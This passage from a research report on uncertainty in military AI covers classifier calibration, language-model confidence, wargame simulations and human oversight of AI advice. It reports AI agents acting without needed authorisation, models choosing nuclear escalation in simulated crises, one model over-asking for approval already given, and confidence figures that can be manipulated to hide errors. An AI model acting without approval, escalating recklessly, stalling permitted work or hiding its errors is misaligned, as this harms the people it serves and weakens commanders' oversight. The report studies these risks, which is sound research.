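| One in 100 | 20 | 19 | 99 | 16% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. In the second row, civilian objects outnumber military ones by 19 to 1, so half of its alarms are false even though only 5% of civilian objects trigger one. If the supplier tested it with equal numbers of tanks and lorries, the 95% in the brochure is correct for that test but will mislead a unit that uses the detector over a town.

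A force that knows the new share can correct the figure. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that an object is military by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Odds of 1 to 19 before the alarm therefore become 1 to 1 after it. The share is hard to know, since analysts are often trying to find out how many military objects are in an area.

Sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors, can use the same multiplication. If a radar with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds rise from even to 19 to 1, which brings the confidence back to 95%. This is valid only if the two sensors err independently, and a steel dummy tank might fool both. If the camera and the radar always erred together, the second alarm would add no information, and the true probability would still be 50% while the screen showed 95%.

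### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one label with a percentage, and the set contains the true label with a chosen frequency, say 90%. (Papers on the method call this frequency "coverage", which here does not mean the share of cases a system answers.) Engineers first set aside some labelled images that the classifier did not train on. For each one they compute an error score, such as 100% minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. With 99 images, they take the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 85%, the set for any new image includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. The vehicle that the classifier rated 63% truck, 23% bus and 14% tank would get the set "truck or bus".

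If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated classifier, though its sets will be larger. But the images must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new one in among the old ones would make no statistical difference. Maven's images from Afghanistan and the Philippines would not meet that condition.

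The 90% is also an average over all cases. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, imagine a skin classifier whose sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients but only 62% of black patients. If 95% of the patients are white, the overall figure is still just over 90%. When they tested a classifier on seven skin conditions, the sets contained the right diagnosis more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. A military classifier that sees thousands of trucks and a few ambulances could likewise reach 90% overall but fall well short of it for ambulances.

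Mehrtens and colleagues also trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three hospitals and applied it to images from two others, where the guarantee failed. The guarantee also failed on images like the original ones when they changed the share that showed tumours, which is another form of the base-rate problem. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee. A hospital can look up how common a disease was last year, but an army entering a new area has no such records and may have no safe way to label 1,000 vehicles correctly.

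Satellite images show similar differences between regions. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) gave each image from five world regions a set of possible labels, drawn from 62 types of place or land use. The sets were meant to contain the true type 90% of the time, and over 50 runs they did so 88.6% of the time. Africa, the Americas and Oceania were near or above the target, while Asia and Europe were harder. A typical set contained seven labels, which may be enough to narrow a search but not to decide on a strike. According to the same paper, a guarantee for each individual image is generally impossible unless the sets become too large to be informative. A guarantee for each of a few named regions is more realistic, and *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a method that achieved it on satellite images. In its tests, ordinary calibration on data-rich regions,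 such as Europe and the Americas, gave worse results in the worst-served region than calibration on a region with little data.

The method is least useful for questions with only two possible answers, such as "military or civilian?", because it can express doubt only by returning both. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy a 90% guarantee by returning both answers in 90% of cases and only the wrong one in the remaining 10%.

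### Clouds, noise and a different radar

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested what happens to confidence when satellite and aerial images get worse. They took 16 existing encoders, trained a simple final layer on each for four collections of images, and then damaged the test images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images, the systems were right 84% of the time on average and had a calibration error of about 4 points. Accuracy then fell as follows:

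| Damage to the image | Average accuracy at level 3 | Average accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, the calibration error was between 32 and 82 points, depending on the encoder. Temperature scaling on 400 clean images made no useful difference. At level 3 cloud, the average error of the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images went from 40.0 points to 40.3. Ensembles of five reduced the error somewhat at level 3 but increased it for one encoder at level 5. A Gaussian-process layer roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, to about 11 points.

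Abstention also failed. On clean images, dropping the least confident tenth of the system's answers raises accuracy. That gain shrank to zero as the images became more damaged, because so many of the errors had high confidence. The encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images were also more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs, so buying the specialised product would not have helped. Testing on clean images would not have helped either, because an encoder's calibration on them gave almost no indication of how it would rank under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues also reviewed 152 papers on these specialised models and found that none reported a calibration measure.

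The heaviest cloud covers the whole picture, and a simple cloud check would remove such images before anyone relied on a label. Moderately damaged images are more worrying, because software that sorts thousands of images may pass them on without anyone looking at them. The damage was synthetic, though, and the encoders stayed fixed, so fully retrained systems might do better. Some newer methods are also more robust. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that, in 3D object detection, ordinary corrections lost most of their benefit on corrupted data, but corrections that accounted for how well the training data covered each case consistently did better.

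Radar works at night and through cloud, but a classifier trained on images from one radar can fail on images from another. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested how well six pretrained models could tell cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats apart in two public collections of satellite radar images, one with a resolution of about 1.5 metres and the other about 20. One model trained on the coarser images classified 64.5% of the sharper ones correctly, but it recognised nearly all the cargo ships, none of the tankers and almost none of the fishing boats. Averaged over the three types, its accuracy was 33.3%, the same as always answering "cargo".

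They then left one type of ship out of the training data and tested whether any uncertainty score would identify it as unfamiliar. Monte Carlo dropout performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 49–52%, probably because they could apply it only to the small final layer. Measuring distance from the typical ship worked much better in some cases, reaching 88% for tankers in the sharper collection, but the best model reached only 48% for tankers in the coarser one. An out-of-distribution detector that worked well in one trial therefore needs a new trial for each sensor and each kind of unfamiliar object.

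### Camouflage and disguise

An enemy can also cause distribution shift on purpose. Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch defence research organisation, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of locating and naming uncamouflaged vehicles, but only 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage. Adding training images with AI-generated camouflage raised the second score to 69.9, and simply drawing black bars across the training vehicles raised it to 62.6. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and detection from a drone may well be harder.

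Stein and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so their test does not show whether the detector's confidence fell along with its accuracy. A robotics experiment suggests that it might not have. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026), objects blocked the camera's view of a target. As the share of scenes in which the target was visible fell from 52% to 16%, the average confidence of Grounding DINO, a detector from the same family as TNO's, rose from 0.48 to 0.51. The confidence of two other detectors did respond to visibility.

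Disguise creates a different problem, because a correct label can still mislead. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied uncrewed attack boats of the kind Houthi forces have used in the Red Sea, some of which are fishing boats with dummies aboard. In digital tests, printed hull patches designed to confuse the camera's software hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 versions made the software label it as a harmless type. A hidden boat still appears on radar, so an alarm that sounds whenever a radar track has no matching camera detection would catch it. That alarm would miss a converted fishing boat, because the camera detects it and correctly labels it a fishing boat, possibly with perfectly calibrated confidence. Neither the label nor the confidence indicates whether the boat carries explosives.

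Reifschneider's remedy is to check whether a boat moves like the type of vessel it is labelled as. The test joined simulated attack runs onto recorded tracks of ordinary vessels. A check on how fast boats approached the protected site flagged 94–95% of those labelled recreational that came straight in at 15 to 20 knots, compared with 12% for a plain speed limit. With both checks in use, 12.3% of ordinary recreational traffic also raised an alarm. If one such boat in 1,000 is an attacker, that means about 120 false alarms for every real one. The check could help harbour staff decide where to look first, but it could not justify opening fire.

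Whoever controls a model can manipulate its uncertainty estimates. Rabanser shows how to artificially lower a model's confidence or conceal its errors while keeping its accuracy high, and proposes calibration audits as part of the defence. An army that buys a classifier should therefore test the classifier's confidence figures on data the supplier has never seen.

None of these experiments tested a fielded military system, and suitable public data are scarce. TNO's test set had only 69 pictures of multi-spectral camouflage, covering four types of vehicle. Reifschneider used ships' own position reports instead of radar tracks because tracks of real attacks are not public. A review of radar target recognition, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), still lists uncertainty estimates among the field's future needs. Armed forces may hold better data in secret, but outsiders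 cannot tell from these experiments how often Maven is right when it reports 90% confidence.

### What no model score captures

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidence measures only how well a label fits an image, not whether the image is recent or shows the right place. Suppose the photograph of the warehouse is three years old, the system is 97% confident that the building was military when the satellite took it, and one in ten such buildings turns civilian each year. The screen shows 97%, but the chance that the warehouse is still military is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 71%.

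A better classifier would not change this. A wrong coordinate or a planted report can do the same damage, and so can an old database entry like the kind described in the preliminary findings on the Minab school strike. The correction has to come from outside the model, from the date of the photograph, an estimate of how fast buildings change, or a new photograph.

### Attaching uncertainty to every record

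In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Reed, a US Air Force major, proposed a military standard that would tag every piece of data with a number for its uncertainty. The number could come from an instrument's measured error or from a statistical estimate, and it would stay with the data as they moved between systems. The standard would apply even to equipment without AI, such as the device that reads fault codes on an F-16.

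Each system would then calculate the uncertainty of its output from the tags on its inputs. If an output y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and their errors are independent, the standard approximation is

u(y)² = (∂y/∂x₁)² × u(x₁)² + (∂y/∂x₂)² × u(x₂)² + …

where u is the uncertainty and each ∂y/∂x is how much the output changes when that input changes a little. If a target's position is a drone's position plus a measured offset, and the two have uncertainties of 3 and 4 metres, the result has an uncertainty of 5 metres.

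Commanders could use the totals to decide what the software may do alone. In Reed's space-surveillance example, software could update the catalogue of objects by itself if it matched sensor data to an object with more than 95% certainty. If the certainty were between 75% and 95%, the software would look for a match in signals intelligence or defer the case to a person.

Reed's other example, drone video of a possible target, does include the quality of the record. The total would depend on the probabilities that the sensor is accurate, that no one has tampered with the video, and that the operator had sound intelligence about where to point the camera. If these are 99%, 99% and 80%, and the three conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 78%. The commander can also see that the intelligence is the weakest part and ask for a fresh check. That would be an improvement over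 a screen that shows only the classifier's 97%.

But someone has to supply the 80%. A laboratory can measure a camera's error, but an analyst has to judge the chance that a database entry is out of date, and an analyst in a hurry may just accept the form's default value. Reed acknowledges that measuring uncertainties is generally expensive and that there are many acceptable ways to estimate them statistically, so tags from two suppliers may not mean the same thing. In very complex systems, the combined uncertainty could also be too large to be useful, though the separate tags would still show where most of it comes from.

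The standard would not correct a number that is already wrong. A classifier calibrated on clean images, like those that Lehmann and colleagues tested, would still attach overconfident figures to cloudy ones, and an automatic rule with a 95% threshold would act on them. The tags would need to include the date and source of the original record and a description of the data last used to check the calibration. Without the source, software can't detect when two records are the same piece of evidence. If two reports derive from the same old database entry and each carries a tag of 90%, software that starts from even odds and treats them as independent will arrive at almost 99%.

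## Tests of language models and AI agents as advisers

Unlike an image classifier, a language model such as the Claude model inside Maven writes free text, so engineers first have to decide what counts as its confidence. They can look at the probabilities it assigns to its words, prompt it to rate its confidence, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

### How to read doubt from a language model

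A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it picked gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but the result depends on the wording as well as the content. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, and a model that always gives that answer still divides its probability between the two wordings. Long answers also tend to get lower probabilities than short ones because they contain more tokens. Users of closed commercial models often cannot see the probabilities.

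One way to avoid the wording problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the token "True". Lin and colleagues cite 2022 research in which large models judged their own answers fairly well when suitably prompted. The same research found that later training on human preferences can make these judgments more overconfident.

Repeated sampling deals with wording more directly. Engineers ask the question perhaps ten times, group the answers by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups:

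entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p) over all groups,

where p is the share of answers in a group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs it is 0.47, and an even split between two meanings gives 1. This takes ten runs instead of one. It is also harder to apply to actions, because two differently worded database queries can return the same records, while the same query can return different records an hour later.

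Agreement among a model's repeated answers does not establish that they are right. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a model that was told a surgeon was a boy's father and answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the answer to a well-known riddle, and the model's training text contained many versions of the riddle. A model that makes this mistake will probably repeat it when asked again, so repeated sampling would show little uncertainty.

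Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is the easiest method, and it works with any model. But the numbers tend to be high and round, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that they shift towards what the user seems to want. In one of their own tests, models looked up articles to answer 300 questions and stated at every step how likely they were to get the final answer right. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 66% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 12.5 points. Google's much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more correctly, at 72%, but its confidence estimates were less reliable, with a calibration error of 24.8 points.

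Models also often go ahead with a task when they lack information or approval they need. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) gave seven models 120 simulated office and computer-administration tasks in which a detail, a confirmation or an authorisation was missing. With no special instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of failing to stop, at 20% of the tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, at 49%. The rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures combine cases of guessing with cases of acting without permission, and several of the models are now old.

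Language models would still guess at some answers even if they were better calibrated. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must invent some answers about facts that appeared only once in its training data. To avoid those errors, a system has to look the fact up, ask someone or decline to answer.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested language models, now well out of date, by having them run invented nations in wargames. Most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use, according to the summary in Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

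In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) asked five models for free-text advice and compared the answers. All five gave inconsistent advice, and the differences went far beyond wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The advice varied less when the models had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because that left fewer reasonable options. Some variation is harmless, since two good staff officers can propose different plans. It becomes a problem when a commander receives one answer without knowing that another run would have recommended the opposite.

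Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran much longer simulations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

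| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases of all-out war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less, a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide tactical campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned its choice into all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn. None of the models used any of the eight options for making a concession, even when they were losing badly.

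GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under a deadline. In games with no time limit, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne admits that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious.

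Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested single decisions instead of whole games. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The team produced 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

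The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of escalation responses, and it was almost always the threat. The average was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, a gap that may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points, but the rise was statistically significant for only three of the models.

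All five runs of a model gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. If all prompts were alike, a model could give its usual answer 84% of the time and still be unanimous over five runs only about that often. The more serious result is that on 24% of prompts, the same model's five runs disagreed about whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons at all, so chance decides whether the staff see a nuclear option. Jensen and colleagues used a common setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. Lowering it would make the answers repeat more often, but it would mostly hide the model's uncertainty.

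A headquarters could accept a model's advice only when five runs match. In this test, that rule would have given it answers to 25% of escalation prompts from DeepSeek and 72% from Gemini. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses, so the rule would not have made the advice safe.

### What a simulation can show about real advice

The two 2026 studies report very different rates of nuclear use, partly because one rate is per game and the other is per response. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, while every model in the study by Jensen and colleagues chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 28% over a game. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, reached nuclear use in 64% of its games in Payne's study.

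The set-up probably explains much of the rest. Payne's models faced an opponent that kept escalating, and they had to act out a leader's personality and try to win a game. They were sometimes told that the opportunity might not come again. A model advising a commander would have a different task, and people would have to act on its advice before any weapon was used. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial.

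So neither study can estimate how often a model would give dangerous advice in a real headquarters. Jensen and colleagues point out that a fielded system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the base model and needs its own tests. Their multiple-choice format also excluded answers that models would otherwise have given. When they added "none of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation responses, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

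The simulations are better at showing what a safety test can miss. A model that is restrained in one set-up may not be restrained under a deadline, and a model that answers well in one run may not do so in the next. Showing this takes a fair comparison between two conditions, but the simulated war doesn't have to be realistic. A buyer could repeat the comparison on the actual product by running each test scenario several times with a deadline and several times without one.

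Most tests don't compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers, so they can't tell whether experts would agree with themselves more than 43% of the time. Experts also disagree with each other, and there are no known correct answers for a nuclear crisis, so a test can measure whether advice is stable without establishing whether it is good.

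### Why doubt builds up over many steps

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes a series of steps towards a goal. An agent that assembles a target folder might search a database, read reports, request an image and write a summary. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. Stadelmann and colleagues give a similar example from visual inspection, where a 5% error rate per image means a 78.5% chance of at least one error in 30 images.

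Errors in real agents are not independent, because each step builds on the ones before. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact relation:

chance that both succeed = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independence gives 81%, while a correlation of 0.5 gives 85.5%. Correlated errors bunch together in the same runs, which leaves more runs with no error at all. Simple multiplication is then too pessimistic, as long as the step probabilities are themselves correct.

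Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores within 50 steps. A built-in planner finds the shortest way to finish from any point, so the team could identify each step that set an agent back. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the step success rates predicted that 49% of runs would get through 20 steps without a setback, but 62% did.

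The agents' stated confidence had the opposite problem. In runs still going after 40 steps, the Qwen agent overstated its chance of success by 42 points on average, and one based on Llama-3.1-8B overstated it by 83. The number of steps taken so far predicted failure better, because long runs usually fail. On the AUROC scale, where random ranking scores 50%, the step count scored 76% for the Qwen agent and 77% for the Llama agent. The agents' own estimates scored 53% and 29%, so a supervisor would have done better to ignore the Llama agent's confidence than to trust it.

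Mistakes also came early. In runs with an error, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and the agents' average confidence in that step was 86% and 84%, respectively. The agent later got back to where it had been in roughly six out of ten of these runs, but only about one in ten finished the chore, because undoing the damage had used up the available steps. These are small models doing housework, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a military system. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became more overconfident late in its runs on the article questions, though this finding is based on only 13 late measurements.

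Statistical guarantees also weaken over many steps. Some robots use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. If the set of plausible next actions contains only one, the robot proceeds, and otherwise it asks. If such a method guarantees an error rate of at most 1% at each step, then without further assumptions it guarantees only that the chance of at least one error over 20 steps is at most 20%.

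### Steps that nobody can undo

Chow's rule sets one confidence threshold from the costs of an error and an abstention. For an agent, those costs change from step to step. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing what would happen with and without an intervention:

value of intervening = expected result if someone steps in − expected result if the agent continues.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three agents each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a human check carries a loss of 2 and catches every error it can still prevent. The first agent is about to open a file, and opening the wrong one would mean a loss of 1. Continuing without the check has an expected loss of 0.1, so the check is not worthwhile. The second agent is about to send coordinates to an aircraft, where an error would mean a loss of 1,000. Continuing without the check has an expected loss of 100, so the check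 has a net benefit of 98. The third agent sent its coordinates a minute ago, and the pilot has released the weapon. The expected loss is still 100, but the check can no longer prevent any of it.

A warning is useful only if it comes before an irreversible step. The agents in ALFWorld had very high confidence when they made their first error, which suggests that warnings based on their own uncertainty would often come too late.

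Under these assumptions, the agent should send the coordinates unchecked only if it is at least 99.8% sure they are correct. This threshold works only if testers have shown that the agent is right at least that often when it reports that level of confidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate in such cases is below 0.2%, they would need about 1,500 cases without an error, under the conditions in which the agent will be used. Few armed forces will have that evidence for a new system in a new theatre.

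Alternatively, a headquarters can decide in advance to require human approval for whole classes of action. Agents might be free to search, read and draft, but need approval to send anything to a weapon, change the no-strike list or delete a record. This does not depend on estimating the agent's confidence, so it still stops an agent that is confidently wrong. But it also stops harmless actions in the same class, which slows people down and gives them a reason to ask for exceptions.

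Gating actions by class can also miss harm that builds up from permitted steps. An agent that only reads and drafts can still put the wrong building in a target folder, and the error reaches the commander as a finished recommendation. Judging individual steps is more useful here. The agent can, for example, flag a source it could not confirm. Lin and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary, because a coarse but reliable gate can limit the worst harm when the estimates for individual steps are wrong.

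### Making an agent stop and give a reason

A good estimate of uncertainty is useful only if the agent acts on it. Lin and colleagues discuss a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robots went ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do. They note that poor calibration may not be the cause, since a model may produce an estimate of uncertainty that the part of the system that chooses actions does not use. This is their interpretation of another group's benchmark, and their own experiments did not test it.

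Similarly, in one turn of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of escalation, then chose to threaten a strategic nuclear attack. This isn't proof that the model had any internal doubt, because models can write plausible explanations that don't match how they reached a decision. But it shows that a model can make a reckless choice even when its written reasoning is reassuringly self-critical.

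Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose "informed abstention", in which an agent pauses because a specific condition is missing, not because of general uncertainty. If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for it. If the agent can't confirm the current state of something, it makes one limited check and hands the case to a person if that fails. If nobody has approved a binding or high-impact step, the agent describes exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval. Each pause leaves a record of what was missing and what happened next.

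The tests used 120 tasks with something missing and 24 similar tasks where the user had supplied everything. In one version, the prompt told the agent to pause when necessary. In another, software outside the agent checked every tool call before it ran, and a separate language model judged whether the user had really given approval.

| Model | No special instructions | Instructions in the prompt | Checks outside the agent |
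|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | stopped 53%, completed 79% | stopped 83%, completed 4% | stopped 90%, completed 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | stopped 62%, completed 29% | stopped 76%, completed 8% | stopped 90%, completed 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | stopped 80%, completed 46% | stopped 82%, completed 63% | stopped 91%, completed 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | stopped 51%, completed 92% | stopped 63%, completed 83% | stopped 88%, completed 75% |

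"Stopped" is the share of tasks with something missing that the agent correctly blocked, and "completed" is the share of properly authorised tasks it finished. Telling GPT-4o to be careful made it almost useless, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The outside checks improved both figures for every model in the table except Llama, which completed fewer authorised tasks.

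There were only 24 legitimate tasks, so 4% is one task, and small differences between models mean little. The outside checks always reported what was missing, but only because the designers built them to do so. The test used staff records and servers, where a database schema defines which fields a request needs. In targeting, someone would have to write those requirements. For the warehouse with the trucks, a rule could stop an agent from nominating the building unless the folder contains an image from the past week. Without that rule, the software would find every required field filled in and accept an old record.

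### The Pentagon's network of agents

In June 2026, the Pentagon announced it would field new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described them as an interoperable network of AI agents that would give commanders better information faster, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Stanley said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Another official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

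Those assurances cover who decides, but the statements in the report do not specify which actions the agents may take without approval, when they must stop, or how they performed in tests. Bloomberg also reviewed revised targeting doctrine from April, which is unclassified but not public. It envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In such systems, people could veto the AI's actions but would not have to approve them first.

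A network of agents has problems that a single agent does not. Agents that share a model or a database can all make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. If one agent stores a guess in shared memory without recording its doubt, another may later read the guess as fact. Lin and colleagues also cite reviews of failures in deployed systems, which found that old data, unclear handovers to people and delays between agents sometimes contributed more than the model's errors. Testing each agent alone would miss most of these problems, so the Pentagon would need to test the whole network, including the people who should take over when an agent stops.

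## Experiments on whether people catch a wrong recommendation

Requiring human approval helps only if the approver can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Most research on this comes from medicine, courts and office work, but a few teams have tested it on military tasks, some with cadets and soldiers. The military results look more reassuring than the civilian ones, though part of the difference comes from the design of the experiments.

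### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest military experiment covered about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final journal version 2024) showed them pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants first practised on five pictures, with no time limit and with feedback on each answer. They then had ten or seven seconds for each of ten test pictures, in which some identifying features were partly or wholly hidden.

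After most answers, the participant received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep the answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether the recommendation was right. The advice was therefore wrong about half the time, even when the adviser was supposedly well tested. These variations produced eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

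Participants changed 23% of their answers after getting advice. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so about half of the recommendations should have contradicted the participant's first answer. Participants therefore switched to the recommended answer in at most about 46% of those cases.

How often participants changed their answers on the AI's advice depended on what they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People with the lowest scores changed 20% of their answers. The rate peaked at 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. A middling score required little knowledge of AI, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants got both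 quiz questions about it fully right. Someone with a middling score had probably read about AI in the news and used a few applications.

The curve counts good and bad changes alike, so it does not directly measure automation bias. A person who changes only wrong answers is using the advice well, however often they do it. In a separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice, those who knew least about AI ended up with the right answer in about half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice, roughly what they would get by following it blindly. For those who knew most, the figure was nearly 70%. The people with the most background changed their answers less often, and the weaker performers among them chose better when to do it. But knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, so the people who had it may differ in other ways, even though Horowitz and Kahn controlled for age,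 sex, education and political views.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment at West Point, the academy that trains officers for the US Army (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and the 236 who took part earned a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

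The two groups had nearly the same average age, about 22, but they differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public got 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. These are the main results:

| What Kahn and colleagues measured | Share of which tasks | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, from a chart | Unclear (see below) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
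| Changed their answer, from the descriptive tables | All tasks with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer to match wrong AI advice | All easier tasks with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, adjusted for differences between the groups | Easier tasks with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer when AI advice was right | All easier tasks with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

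The first two rows should match, but the chart's rates are about half as high. The tables' rates are clearly based on 2,072 tasks for the cadets and 6,254 for the public. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the chart's rates for each kind of adviser may be shares of all the tasks with advice, not just those with that adviser. For the public, these rates were 12.1% with the AI and 11.1% with the human analyst. They add up to 23.2%, almost exactly the figure in the table. If each were a share of the tasks with that adviser, the overall rate would lie between them. The cadets' two rates add up to 12.6%, which fits this explanation less well. On either basis, the cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the public did.

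Testing also influenced the cadets more than the public. Measured as in the chart, cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. The public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Neither group responded much to whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence of reliability, which is what West Point tries to teach.

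In this experiment, the adviser described as "extensively tested" was wrong as often as the other one, and the cadets had no way to know that in advance. The result shows that cadets act on what they are told about a system's testing. An honest test report is therefore a safeguard, but an inflated one could do the most harm among people who take such reports seriously.

### How often wrong advice got through

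For an approval gate, the most important result is how often people followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues measured this only on the easier tasks, where a careful look at the picture could reveal the right answer. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice 20 times in 516 tasks, and the public did so 143 times in 1,592. But those totals seem to include tasks where the advice was right, which make up about half of them. The adjusted rates, which count only tasks with wrong advice, are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

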